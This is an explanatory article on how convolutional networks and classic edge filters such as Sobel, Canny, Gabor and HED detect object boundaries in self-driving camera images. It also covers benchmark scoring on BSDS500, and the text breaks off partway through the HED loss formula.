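# How convolutional networks detect object boundaries in self-driving vision, and how well their inner workings are understood

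## Images, edges and trained networks: the background

A convolutional neural network is a program that applies the same small arithmetic steps at every position of an image, layer after layer, until the result describes what the image shows. Cars that steer or brake with the help of cameras use such networks to find the boundaries of the road, vehicles and people. An automatic procedure called training sets the numbers inside the network from examples.

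A car is driving down a city street on a bright day. A pale lorry is crossing the junction ahead, and the upper part of its side is against a hazy white sky. Closer to the car, a tree casts a shadow across the road. A human driver would brake for the lorry and drive over the shadow, but could hardly explain how they told the two apart.

A camera image is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel, that record how much light reached each point of the sensor. On a common scale, 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour image has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue. Suppose that in greyscale the sky is 0.95, the side of a lorry is 0.93, the sunlit road is 0.50 and the road in a tree's shadow is 0.20. (These values are invented but realistic.) The values differ by only 0.02 between the lorry and the sky, where there is an object boundary. They differ by 0.30, fifteen times as much, between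 the sunlit and shaded road, where there is none.

### Edges and object boundaries

An edge is a place in an image where brightness or colour changes abruptly. An object boundary is a place where one physical thing ends and another begins, whether or not the brightness changes there. In *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries*, Martin, Fowlkes and Malik (2004) describe boundaries in terms of "pixel ownership", meaning that the pixels on one side belong to one object or surface and the pixels on the other side belong to a different one.

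The rim of the tree's shadow is therefore an edge but not an object boundary, since the pixels on both sides belong to the same road. There is almost no edge along the top of the lorry, even though the object ends there. Edges and object boundaries coincide elsewhere in the scene, such as where the lorry's black tyres meet the sunlit asphalt, and they do so often enough to make edges a sensible place to start looking for objects.

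The trouble comes from how light gets into a camera. Barrow and Tenenbaum (1978), in *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images*, wrote down the simplest case, a matt surface under a single small light source:

L = I × R × cos i

Here L is the brightness in the image, I the strength of the light falling on the surface, R the fraction of light the surface reflects, and i the angle at which the light arrives. In the tree's shadow, R and i are the same as on the road beside it, and only I has dropped, to two fifths of its value in the example above. The lorry's pale paint in strong sun happens to be about as bright as the sky. The camera records only L, and infinitely many combinations of I, R and i can produce the same L. Barrow and Tenenbaum concluded that the edge-finding programs of their day had no basis for deciding which brightness differences marked the surface of an object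 and which marked a shadow. They contrasted camera images with those from a laser rangefinder, which measures distance directly and whose images contained no shadows.

Besides shadows, Bansal, Kowdle and colleagues list other sources of edges in *Which Edges Matter?*, including changes of material, changes in the direction a surface faces, and places where one thing hides part of another. A white lane line is a change of material, from road surface to paint. No object ends there in the sense that matters for a collision, but the car still has to find the line. Software that discarded every edge that wasn't an object boundary would lose the lanes along with the shadows.

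### How a convolutional network computes

The basic part of the network is the filter, a small grid of numbers called weights. In convolution, the software lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the whole image. Mathematicians define convolution with the filter flipped first, but *Convolutions for Images*, in Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the difference has no effect on the output when training sets the weights. With suitable weights, the sum is large where the image has, for example, a vertical edge, and near zero where the brightness is even.

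A filter for a colour image has to cover all three colour grids at once. A filter five pixels wide and five high therefore has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, to which the network adds one more number, the bias, a constant that shifts every sum up or down. After that comes a threshold function, usually the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero and leaves positive results alone. The whole calculation at one position is

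output = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the input values under the filter, the w's its weights and b the bias.

Applying the filter across the image produces a new grid, with one response for each position of the filter. This grid is one output channel of the network, called a unit. Many authors write "neuron" instead. Some sources, including Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, count each position in the grid as a separate neuron, although all of them share one filter.

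A layer is a set of units that work on the same input. A first layer might have several dozen filters and so produce several dozen grids, which the second layer takes as input just as the first took the three colours. Each second-layer filter has weights for every grid, so it can give positive weight to a vertical edge at one spot and negative weight to a patch of even texture beside it. Without the threshold, two convolutions in a row would be equivalent to a single convolution with a larger filter, and a fifty-layer network could compute only what a single layer can.

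Using the same filter everywhere assumes that a pattern of pixels worth detecting in one part of the image is worth detecting in the others. It also greatly reduces the number of values the network must learn. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 pixels by 11 by 3 colours, and applies them at 55 × 55 positions. By Stanford CS231n's count, that layer would need 105,705,600 values if every position had separate weights, but needs only 34,944 with sharing.

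The other assumption is that neighbouring pixels are related. An older type of network connects every unit to every pixel and takes no account of which pixels are neighbours. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that if the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same random way and such a network is retrained, it reaches exactly the same accuracy, even though the pictures now look like static to a person. A convolutional network, by contrast, depends on how the pixels are arranged. The idea came partly from biology. In experiments on cats and monkeys from 1959 on, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells early in the visual part of the brain respond to edges and bars at particular angles within small regions of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima built layers of such local detectors in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and collaborators trained a network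 of this kind to read handwritten ZIP codes. Convolutional networks are still widely used in computer vision, alongside a newer design called the vision transformer.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the original image whose pixels can affect its response. A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer has a receptive field of 3 × 3 pixels. A 3 × 3 filter in the second layer draws on nine first-layer responses whose patches overlap, so its receptive field is 5 × 5 pixels, and in the third layer it is 7 × 7. In general, n layers of k × k filters that move one pixel at a time have a receptive field 1 + n(k − 1) pixels across. A network would therefore need about a hundred layers of 3 × 3 filters before one unit could depend on the full length of a lorry 200 pixels long. Designers make the receptive field grow faster by letting filters skip positions. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and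 move four pixels at a time, so a 3 × 3 filter placed directly on their output would span 19 pixels.

Receptive field size matters because small patches are ambiguous. In a 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on perception, the lecturer points out that an object's edge can be obvious in the whole picture but unclear up close. Three pixels across the edge of the tree's shadow go from light to dark, as do three pixels across the edge of a dark car parked on the same road. The information that distinguishes the two is mostly outside those pixels, in the shape of the dark region or the wheels beneath it, and only units with larger receptive fields can use it.

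### What the designer chooses and what training sets

Training begins with random weights. For a network that is to mark object boundaries, people first prepare examples by tracing the outlines of things in a large number of photographs. The software runs the network on one of these photographs, and the output at first is nonsense. A formula known as the loss then turns the mismatch between the output and the human tracing into a single number, for instance by squaring the error at each pixel and adding up the squares. For every weight w in the network, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

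new w = old w − η × (∂loss / ∂w)

The factor η, the learning rate, sets the size of each step in this procedure, which is called gradient descent. The software repeats the step over the whole collection of examples, usually many times. Dive into Deep Learning demonstrates the procedure on a filter with just two weights. The weights started at random values and after ten steps were very close to those of the edge filter written by hand earlier in the book.

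The designer chooses the number of layers, the number and size of the filters in each layer, how far the filters move at each step, and whether to pad the image with a border of zeros so that the grid keeps its size. The designer also chooses the threshold function, the loss, and the learning rate. The example images and what people mark in them are also the designer's choice, and they have more influence than any of these. Training then sets the weights and biases. In the first layer of AlexNet, the designers chose 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, moving four pixels at a time with no padding, and training set the layer's 34,944 weights and biases.

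The loss depends only on the network's final output, so training does not require a unit in the middle of the network to respond to wheels, shadows or anything else that a person has a word for. If a unit does respond to such a thing, it is because doing so happened to lower the loss.

### What a car needs from its cameras

*Convolutional neural networks* (George, 2020) describes the task as a substitute for human sight and treats it mainly as labelling, in which the network assigns a photograph to a category such as pedestrian, lane marking or pothole. To steer, a car also needs to know where things are in the image. Its perception software has to locate the lanes and the kerb, which is difficult when kerb and pavement are the same grey concrete. It also has to find the other road users and their boundaries, and identify the free space, meaning the area of road that the car can enter without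 hitting anything. In the street scene, missing a boundary along the lorry could extend the free space into the lorry, while detecting a false boundary at the shadow could cut the free space short and make the car brake unnecessarily.

How much such an error matters depends on who is driving. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), issued by UNECE, the UN body that oversees international vehicle rules, a driver assistance system may steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. This is level 2 on the widely used scale of the engineering association SAE. Automated driving begins at level 3, where the system performs the entire driving task within the conditions it was designed for, and the driver, if there is one, may stop paying attention. The first global rules for fully driverless systems came only in June 2026. They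 require the systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A driver using assistance is supposed to make up for software that has missed the lorry, but an automated system has to manage without that person.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, distinguishes hazards caused by malfunctions from hazards that arise "without system faults". The second group includes missed and false detections, as well as disturbances from shadows and sunlight. For example, a network may fail to detect a lorry's outline even though the camera and processor are working correctly.

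An engineer can read every weight in a network and recompute every sum that led to a result. It is less clear what the engineer learns from this about why the network marks the edge of a lorry or misses it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had the same kind of access to an image-recognition network and spent thousands of hours studying its units one by one. They made discoveries, but wrote in *Zoom In* that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model."

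## How one filter detects a difference in brightness

Single filters are the part of a vision network that people understand best, partly because engineers wrote them by hand long before training produced any. The best-known handwritten one dates from 1968, when Irwin Sobel, a doctoral student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project, presented it in a seminar with a fellow student, Gary Feldman. Sobel never published it. 彭 (2014), in *作者40年后谈Sobel算子的由来和定义*, reprinted Sobel's own history of the filter, which reached other researchers through a colleague's paper and a footnote in a 1973 textbook. The version for vertical edges has nine weights:

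```
−1   0  +1
−2   0  +2
−1   0  +1
```

Cameras usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white. Suppose the filter lies across a vertical edge, with brightness a in the left and middle columns and b in the right column. The middle column has zero weights and drops out, so the response is

(b + 2b + b) − (a + 2a + a) = 4(b − a)

A vertical edge between nearly black (10) and fairly bright (200) gives 4 × 190 = 760. An evenly lit surface gives zero however bright it is, because the weights add up to zero. A horizontal edge also gives zero, since the left and right columns match.

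In a slightly duller frame of the street scene with the lorry, the sunlit road has brightness 140 and the shaded road 60, so the filter's response at the shadow's edge is 4 × (60 − 140) = −320. The sky has brightness 200 and the lorry 210, so the response at the lorry's upright rear edge is 40. The shadow's response is eight times as large in magnitude. The Stanford system counted a point as an edge if the squared response exceeded a chosen threshold. Any threshold low enough to keep the lorry's edge also keeps the shadow's, and a threshold between the two squared responses keeps only the shadow's.

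In *Sobel Edge Detector*, Fisher, Perkins and colleagues (2003) demonstrate the filter on a dark object against a light background. They mention that the lighting was carefully arranged to avoid shadows, which can't be done on a street.

Sobel derived the weights by averaging brightness differences along the four lines that join opposite neighbours in a 3 × 3 patch: one horizontal, one vertical and two diagonal. For each line, he divided the difference by the distance between the two pixels and treated the result as an arrow along the line. The sum of the four arrows gives an estimate of the gradient, which is the direction and steepness of the fastest rise in brightness. Diagonal neighbours are √2 times as far apart as horizontal ones, which shortens their arrows by a factor of √2. The horizontal part of a diagonal arrow is smaller than the arrow itself by another factor of √2. Each diagonal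 pair therefore counts half as much as the horizontal pair, which gives the weights 1, 2, 1.

The nine weights give only the horizontal part of the gradient, Gx. The same grid turned by 90 degrees gives the vertical part, Gy, and the strength of an edge at any angle is √(Gx² + Gy²). Where brightness changes at a constant rate, the result is eight times the true change per pixel. *The Sobel operator*, a University of Washington course slide, explains that leaving out the factor of 1/8 that would correct this makes no difference to finding edges.

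All filters of this type measure absolute differences. Garnung Menéndez (2026) points out in *From the Superderivative to a Relative-Gradient Edge Operator* that a jump of ten levels gives the same response on a background of 5 as on a background of 200, though a person would notice it far more easily on the dark one. Dividing the response by the local brightness would correct for this, but it would make the lorry's edge even weaker relative to the shadow's. The shadow changes the road's brightness by a factor of 2.3, while the lorry and the sky differ by a factor of only 1.05, so on a logarithmic scale the difference at the shadow's edge is 17 times as large.

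### Edges in two directions

In a convolutional network, the response next goes through the threshold function, and ReLU turns the shadow's −320 into zero. The network would then have a response where the road goes from dark to bright but none where it goes from bright to dark. The remedy is a second filter with all the signs reversed. Its response is −z wherever the first filter's is z, and for any number z

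ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|

because at least one of the two terms is always zero and the other is the size of z.

| Edge, from left to right | z | ReLU(z) | ReLU(−z) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly black to bright (10 to 200) | 760 | 760 | 0 | 760 |
| Into the shadow (140 to 60) | −320 | 0 | 320 | 320 |
| Out of the shadow (60 to 140) | 320 | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| Sky to lorry (200 to 210) | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

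A unit in the second layer that gives both grids a weight of 1 responds to the edge whichever side is brighter.

Training also produces this solution. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) matched each filter in AlexNet's first layer with the filter most nearly opposite to it. The match tended to be close to a negative copy, which was not true of random filters, and the pairing faded in deeper layers. They proposed that because ReLU discards negative responses, the network has to learn a second filter to capture them.

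They tested this by building networks that keep both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) from each filter, and the pairs disappeared. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such a network with half as many weights as the original had a lower error rate (9.4% against 10.2%). A network that kept only the absolute value had an error rate of 10.3%. On a harder collection with a hundred categories, keeping only the absolute value reduced errors, but keeping both signs reduced them more.

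It makes sense to keep the sign of the filter's output, because the absolute values are the same for a painted lane line and a dark seam in pale concrete. The lane line is a dark-to-bright edge followed closely by a bright-to-dark one, and the seam has the same edges in reverse order.

Colour also complicates edge detection, because a first-layer filter has separate weights for red, green and blue. Le and Kayal (2020) proved in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks* that no single unit of the usual kind can tell edges of arbitrary colours from random noise. A unit compares a weighted sum with a threshold, which divides the space of all possible patches in two with a flat surface. Noise patches cluster in the middle of that space, where both halves of a patch have about the same average colour. Edge patches surround them, so no flat surface can separate the two.

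In their experiment, a single unit trained on this task scored 50%, no better than guessing, while a small network that combined three first-layer filters scored 99.9%. They also tested VGG-16, a network trained on ordinary photographs. Its best first-layer unit scored about 56%, and some units passed 90% for most edge angles, but only from the third layer on. "Edge detector" is therefore a loose name for a first-layer unit, which responds to edges that run at a certain angle, are brighter on a certain side and have certain colours.

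### Noise and Canny's method

Camera sensors add random noise to every pixel, and a filter that responds to differences in brightness also responds to this noise. The Sobel filter reduces the problem slightly by combining three rows of pixels. Compared with subtracting one pixel from another in a single row, it makes the signal four times as large but the noise only about 2.4 times as large, because independent errors partly cancel.

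Noise makes it harder to separate edges from the background with a threshold. Fisher and colleagues first ran the filter on a clean depth image, in which pixels record distance instead of brightness, and a threshold of 150 picked out every edge. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 15 levels, and could no longer find a threshold that removed all the noise and kept the edges. Noise of that size gives Gx and Gy each a standard deviation of 15 × √12, or about 52. About one point in 65 on a blank surface would then exceed 150 by chance, and the lorry's response of 40 would be lost in the noise.

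The usual remedy is to blur the image first. Software replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, with weights that fall off from the centre along a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. This also blurs the edges. Canny (1986), in *A Computational Approach to Edge Detection*, calculated the trade-off for a sharp step in brightness. Widening a filter by a factor of w improves the signal-to-noise ratio by √w but makes the position of the edge less accurate by the same factor. For example, making a filter four times as wide doubles the signal-to-noise ratio and halves the accuracy of the edge's position.

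On those two criteria alone, the best filter is a block of −1s next to a block of +1s. But on a noisy edge, this filter's response has many small peaks close together, so software would mark the same edge several times. Canny therefore also required one edge to give one peak. The best shape is then a smooth curve with a negative lobe and a positive lobe, close to the first derivative of a Gaussian. Canny used the derivative of a Gaussian, which performs about 20% worse than the optimum but takes much less computation. The Sobel filter roughly approximates the same shape.

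Canny's method blurs the image, computes the gradient at every pixel and then thins the result. Thinning is necessary because even a perfectly sharp edge gives the full Sobel response at two neighbouring positions, and a blurred edge gives a ridge several pixels wide. To reduce the edge to a thin line, the software compares each pixel with the pixels on either side of it, straight across the edge, and keeps it only if its gradient is the largest.

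The last step is to apply thresholds to the filter's response. With a single threshold, an edge whose response fluctuates around that value breaks up into dashes. Canny used two thresholds, the high one set at two to three times the low. The software accepts every point above the high threshold, then follows the line from there for as long as the response stays above the low one.

Suppose the thresholds are 150 and 60, and the lorry's outline runs past a dark building (response 400), a grey cloud (90) and the pale sky (40). The software traces the outline from the building past the cloud and stops at the sky. It would discard the stretch at the cloud if that were a separate line, which is how the method removes most isolated noise.

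Raising the high threshold removes more false lines, but it also loses objects whose whole outline is faint. Lowering the low threshold closes gaps, but it also extends detected lines into cracks and texture. With the low threshold at 30, the lorry's outline would be complete, but any seam in the tarmac that touches a strong edge and gives a response above 30 would also appear. The shadow is still detected as an edge at all of these settings.

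Changing the width of the blur doesn't separate object boundaries from other edges. Canny ran filters of several widths, starting with the narrowest, and added edges from a wider filter only where the narrower ones could not account for its response. In many images, the wider filters added mostly shadows, shading and edges between textures.

### Gabor filters and the visual cortex

The edge-detecting cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats' brains work in a similar way to these filters. They found them by accident in 1958, while showing a cat round spots of light and dark and listening to a single brain cell over a loudspeaker. They had little success for hours, until they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument. *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel as saying that the cell then "went off like a machine gun". The edge of the slide, rather than the dot, had triggered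 the cell by casting a faint, straight shadow on the cat's retina, at the angle of line to which the cell responded.

Hubel and Wiesel called the cells that behaved most regularly "simple cells". According to *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative*, a simple cell has distinct regions where light excites or inhibits it, and it roughly adds up their contributions, which cancel out in even light. Similarly, the Sobel filter computes a weighted sum using positive and negative weights that add up to zero. Because a cell cannot fire at a negative rate, models of simple cells usually cut the sum off at zero, as ReLU does.

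The standard mathematical description of these cells is the Gabor filter, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the formula as

G(x, y) = A · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos((2π/λ)(x cos θ + y sin θ) − φ)

The exponential is a round patch that fades towards its rim, and σ sets its size. The cosine fills the patch with alternating positive and negative stripes. λ sets the spacing of the stripes, θ sets their angle, and φ shifts them sideways. A scales the whole filter. When φ is 0, a positive stripe runs through the middle and the filter responds to a bright line. When φ is 90 degrees, a negative and a positive stripe meet in the middle, and the filter responds to an edge, as a larger and smoother Sobel filter would. Shifting φ by a further 180 degrees swaps the positive and negative stripes to give the filter's opposite-sign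 partner.

Jones and Palmer (1987) concluded that the Gabor function was a "useful and reasonably accurate description" of most spatial aspects of simple cells' receptive fields.

### What training produces

The 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer started as random weights, 363 in each, rather than as Sobel or Gabor filters. Training adjusted them only to make the network better at naming the object in a photograph. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, shows the filters after training. Many are striped patches at various angles and spacings, much like Gabor filters, and others are blobs of colour.

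This is a common result. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), first-layer filters often become edge and blob detectors whatever the network's task. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports Gabor-like filters among the 64 in the first layer of ResNet-34, a later network.

Training doesn't always produce Gabor-like filters, though. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared several ways of training a network on CIFAR-10. The first-layer filters came out as patches of contrasting colours, and no training method made them markedly more Gabor-like than random weights. The untrained network's responses also matched scans of the human primary visual cortex slightly better than those of the network trained by gradient descent. A resemblance between trained filters and brain cells is therefore weak evidence that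 the two process images in the same way.

Better evidence that such filters are useful comes from *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025), which studied ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Earlier work had grouped millions of trained filters and reduced them to eight, which resemble blurs, sharpening filters and small difference filters. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced these with eight filters written as formulas. A network limited to those eight classified photographs almost as accurately as one that learned its filters freely in training.

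These eight shapes appear at every depth of ConvNeXt, but they don't fully explain the network. A difference filter in a deep layer computes differences in whatever grid it receives, and its shape doesn't show what that grid represents.

### Why a first-layer filter is easy to understand

In the first layer, the input grids are the red, green and blue values of the image, so an AlexNet filter's 363 weights can be printed as a colour picture, 11 pixels by 11. This picture shows the pattern to which the unit responds most strongly, because among all patches x with the same sum of squares, the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ is largest when x is proportional to w. A filter in AlexNet's second layer has 1,200 weights, which apply to 48 grids of first-layer responses, so printing them doesn't produce a picture of anything in the street.

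Because a filter has so few weights, we can also work out which patterns that aren't edges will produce the same response as one. If a single pixel is 20 levels brighter than its surroundings and lies under one of the Sobel filter's weights of 2, the response is 40, the same as for the edge of the lorry.

Finally, Sobel stated that the filter was meant to estimate the gradient, so anyone can check whether it does. AlexNet's striped filters had no stated purpose, but researchers could recognise them because engineers and physiologists had already described filters of that kind.

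## Why an edge is not an object boundary, and how networks learn the difference

No threshold on the Sobel filter's response can pick out the object boundaries in the street scene. The lorry's rear edge gives a response of 40 and the shadow's edge gives 320, so any minimum low enough to keep the lorry's edge also keeps the shadow's. Rejecting strong edges instead would remove the boundary of a black tyre, which has brightness 30 and gives a response of 440 against the sunlit road.

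If a dark car parked on this road has brightness 60 in the image, each row of the nine pixels across its edge has the values 140, 140, 60, the same as at the shadow's edge. Any rule that uses only those nine numbers, however complex, gives the same answer at both edges, so it is wrong at one of them.

In *The Role of Image Understanding in Contour Detection*, Zitnick and Parikh (2012) found that local rules do poorly on difficult photographs. They picked 240 points in 185 photographs, half of them on object boundaries, with equal shares of low, medium and high contrast. People confirmed the labels of 196 points. A threshold on the brightness gradient classified 58.3% of these correctly and Canny's method 63.9%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Both would probably do better on points picked at random, since boundaries tend to have high contrast.

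### The hard cases

*RINDNet* (Pu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) follows the vision scientist David Marr in sorting edges into four types by their physical cause. An edge can come from a change in how much light a surface reflects (a lane line), in the light falling on it (a shadow), in the direction it faces (the road meeting the kerb) or in its distance from the camera (the top of a lorry against the sky). Most object boundaries are jumps in distance, but some are changes in the direction the surface faces, such as the line where a tyre touches the road.

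Textured surfaces such as cobbles, leaves and brickwork are difficult for a different reason. They contain many strong edges, none of which is the boundary of anything a driver cares about. Martin and colleagues wrote that Canny's method "fires wildly" in such regions. Canny's method also misses the boundary between two textures with similar average brightness, such as a hedge in front of a mossy wall.

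Reflections are even worse. A wet road can show an upside-down copy of the lorry, with wheels and lights, and a shop window can show a car that is behind the camera. These copies have the right shapes and colours for a vehicle, so recognising the object makes the mistake more likely. Their position, below the real lorry or inside a window frame, shows that they are reflections.

Finally, some objects match their background. One of Martin and colleagues' photographs shows a man whose shoulder has no visible edge along the top. None of the detectors they tested found a boundary there, but the people who outlined the photograph drew one with "surprising agreement", because they knew where a shoulder had to be. The pale lorry against the hazy sky is similar, although the two differ by ten brightness levels.

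### Cues beyond brightness

Colour helps distinguish shadows from changes of material. In shade, red, green and blue drop by similar factors (blue slightly less, because light from the sky still arrives), whereas a change of material often alters their proportions. Colour can therefore help tell a yellow line from a shadow, but it doesn't help separate a grey car from a grey road.

Blur also helps distinguish the edge of a shadow from the edge of an object. The sun appears about half a degree wide, so a shadow's edge is gradual, and its width is about a hundredth of the distance between the object and the surface it shades. A branch five metres above the road casts a shadow with an edge about five centimetres wide, while the edge of a lorry in focus is sharp. But the shadow right next to a tyre is also sharp, and a moving or out-of-focus object is blurred.

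To use texture, Martin and colleagues drew a circle around each point and cut it in half. They ran 13 small filters over the image and sorted the responses into a few dozen kinds of pattern. They then counted how often each kind occurred in the two halves and compared the shares, g and h, with the formula

χ² = ½ Σ (gᵢ − hᵢ)² / (gᵢ + hᵢ)

In an example with only two kinds of pattern, leafy and bricklike, if one half of the circle is 80% leafy and the other is 20% leafy, then χ² = ½ × (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.36. Inside the hedge, both halves are 80% leafy, so χ² is zero however many edges the leaves have.

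They compared brightness and colour between the half-circles in the same way, and fitted a formula for the probability of a boundary to human drawings:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −3.08 + 0.31B + 0.53C + 0.44T

B, C and T are the differences in brightness, colour and texture, each divided by its standard deviation. A large difference in brightness alone (B = 6) gives a probability of 23%. This low value is roughly appropriate for a shadow on a road. If colour and texture also differ (C = T = 4), the probability is 93%. Martin and colleagues tried several more complicated ways of combining the three cues, but none was clearly better than this weighted sum. The lorry's edge is still a problem because the paint and the haze are both pale and smooth, so all three differences are small.

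The remaining cues are shape and context, which need a larger view. Zitnick and Parikh showed people square patches between 7 and 127 pixels wide, centred on their test points, and asked whether two marked spots lay on the same object. With the smallest patches, people did about as well as Canny's method. Their accuracy rose with patch size, from about 65% to 85%.

Part of the improvement came from recognising objects. When Zitnick and Parikh turned patches upside down or swapped their colour channels, people recognised fewer objects and judged boundaries less accurately. The researchers put the benefit of recognition at four to six percentage points. But even where people had failed to recognise the objects and had misjudged which places had a jump in depth, larger patches raised their accuracy from 64% to 78%. Zitnick and Parikh attribute this mainly to long smooth outlines and to texture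 seen over a wider area, though they allow that other knowledge may have contributed. So a network that can't recognise a lorry might still find much of its outline if its units have large enough receptive fields.

### Scoring a detector against human drawings

The usual test is BSDS500, a set of 500 photographs with outlines drawn by people. It grew out of a collection that *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images* (Martin, Fowlkes and colleagues, 2001) describes. The researchers asked people to divide each photograph into pieces that each represent "a distinguished thing in the image", using any cue they liked. The usual citation for the present version is *Contour Detection and Hierarchical Image Segmentation* (Arbelaez, Maire and colleagues, 2011). This version has 200 photographs for training, 100 for tuning and 200 for testing. Between four and nine people outlined each photograph,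 according to *Analysis of the Robustness of an Edge Detector Based on Cellular Automata* (2025).

These people disagreed mostly about how much detail to draw. One person might outline only the lorry, while another might also outline its cab, windows and wheels. In the 2001 collection, one person could divide a photograph into ten times as many pieces as another.

The original selection for the Berkeley collection left out photographs without a recognisable object, such as neon signs reflected on wet pavement, so the collection barely tests one of the hard cases for driving. Many of its outlines mark changes in surface colour rather than object boundaries, which is why Zitnick and Parikh chose a different set of photographs. A detector can therefore earn credit for outlining a painted arrow if the human annotators outlined it too.

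The boundary score combines two shares. Precision is the share of the detector's boundary pixels that match a human-drawn line, and recall is the share of human-drawn pixels that the detector found. The score is

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one person has drawn the lorry's outline, 200 pixels long, and nothing else. A detector based on brightness could give these results at three thresholds:

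| Threshold | Outline pixels found | False pixels | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 140 | 100 (shadow) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Low | 200 | 300 (shadow, cracks) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The medium threshold scores best, although it misses the 60 pixels along the sky and marks the shadow. The benchmark tries many thresholds and reports the score from the single threshold that works best across the whole set of photographs. This score, called ODS, is the boundary score used here. A second score, OIS, allows a different threshold for each photograph and is usually slightly higher.

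A match doesn't have to be exact, because people don't trace boundaries exactly. On BSDS500 the tolerance is 0.75% of the image's diagonal, or about 4.3 pixels in a photograph of 481 by 321. If a lorry 12 metres long spans 200 pixels, the tolerance is about 26 centimetres on the lorry. Each human-drawn pixel can match only one of the detector's, so drawing a line twice lowers the detector's precision.

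With several drawings, a detected pixel counts as false only if it matches nobody's line, while recall is averaged over all the drawings. Suppose the second person drew 300 pixels, covering the same outline plus the windows and wheels. A detector that finds exactly the outline has a precision of 1, a recall of (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83 and a score of 0.91.

### Canny, people and networks

Reported scores for Canny's method on this test vary. Xie and Tu (2015), in *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection*, list it at 0.600. *Rule-Based Spatial Mixture-of-Experts U-Net for Explainable Edge Detection* (2026) gives it 0.545, below the plain Sobel filter's 0.577. Mali (2026), in *Fast Path, Exact Path*, obtained 0.476 with a version for low-cost chips and 0.508 with the version in OpenCV, a popular software library. Garnung Menéndez reached 0.658 on the 100 tuning photographs by choosing the best amount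 of blur.

The highest and lowest of these scores differ by 0.18, as much as the scores of Canny's method and the network that Xie and Tu introduced, so it is safest to compare scores within one table. Within each table, the network scored higher than Canny's method, by 0.782 to 0.600 in Xie and Tu's test and by 0.769 to 0.545 in the 2026 test.

People score a median of about 0.80, which Martin and colleagues found in 2004 by comparing each person's drawing with the other drawings of the same photograph, using a slightly looser tolerance of 1% of the diagonal. Many networks now score higher, but that is not good evidence that they detect boundaries better than people do. A person makes one drawing at one level of detail, whereas a network outputs a probability for every pixel and the evaluation picks the threshold that gives the highest score on the test photographs, as *Amped* (2026) describes.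 Networks also learn from several people's drawings, so they can learn to mark the lines that most people would draw, which helps their score because they are tested against people's drawings.

### Holistically-Nested Edge Detection

Much of the later work followed the design of Xie and Tu's network, usually called HED. HED starts from VGG-16, a network trained to name the objects in photographs. Xie and Tu removed the last layers, which produce the names, and kept the 13 convolutional layers, which are arranged in five stages. Between stages, the network halves the width and height of its grids, so each value in a later stage covers a larger part of the photograph, but the later stages locate things less precisely.

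At the end of each stage, a small added layer combines all the grids into one map of likely boundaries. The software enlarges this map to the size of the photograph. HED thus produces five maps, called side outputs, in a single pass. A final layer adds them up with five trained weights, h₁ to h₅, and a function σ squeezes each sum into the range from 0 to 1:

fused map = σ(h₁A₁ + h₂A₂ + h₃A₃ + h₄A₄ + h₅A₅)

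The A's are the five maps before squeezing. All five weights start at 1/5.

| Output | Receptive field, in pixels | Spacing of positions, in pixels | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.595 |
| Stage 2 | 14 | 2 | 0.697 |
| Stage 3 | 40 | 4 | 0.738 |
| Stage 4 | 92 | 8 | 0.740 |
| Stage 5 | 196 | 16 | 0.606 |
| Fused map | – | – | 0.782 |

The first stage uses patches of 5 by 5 pixels and scores about the same as Canny's method. Scores then rise as the receptive field grows, which fits the results from people looking at patches. The fifth stage could cover almost the whole 200-pixel lorry, but it has only one position for every 16 pixels, so its lines are too coarse to score well. Still, adding its map to a plain average of the first four raised the score from 0.760 to 0.774.

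During training, each side output has its own loss, in addition to the loss for the fused map. Removing the side-output losses lowered the fused score only from 0.782 to 0.771, but the individual maps changed a lot, and the deeper ones lost many important boundaries.

The loss also has to cope with how rare boundaries are. About 90% of the pixels in a typical photograph are not on one. Xie and Tu therefore gave the two groups different weights:

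loss = −β × (sum of log p over boundary pixels) − (1 − β) × (sum of log(1 − p) over other pixels)

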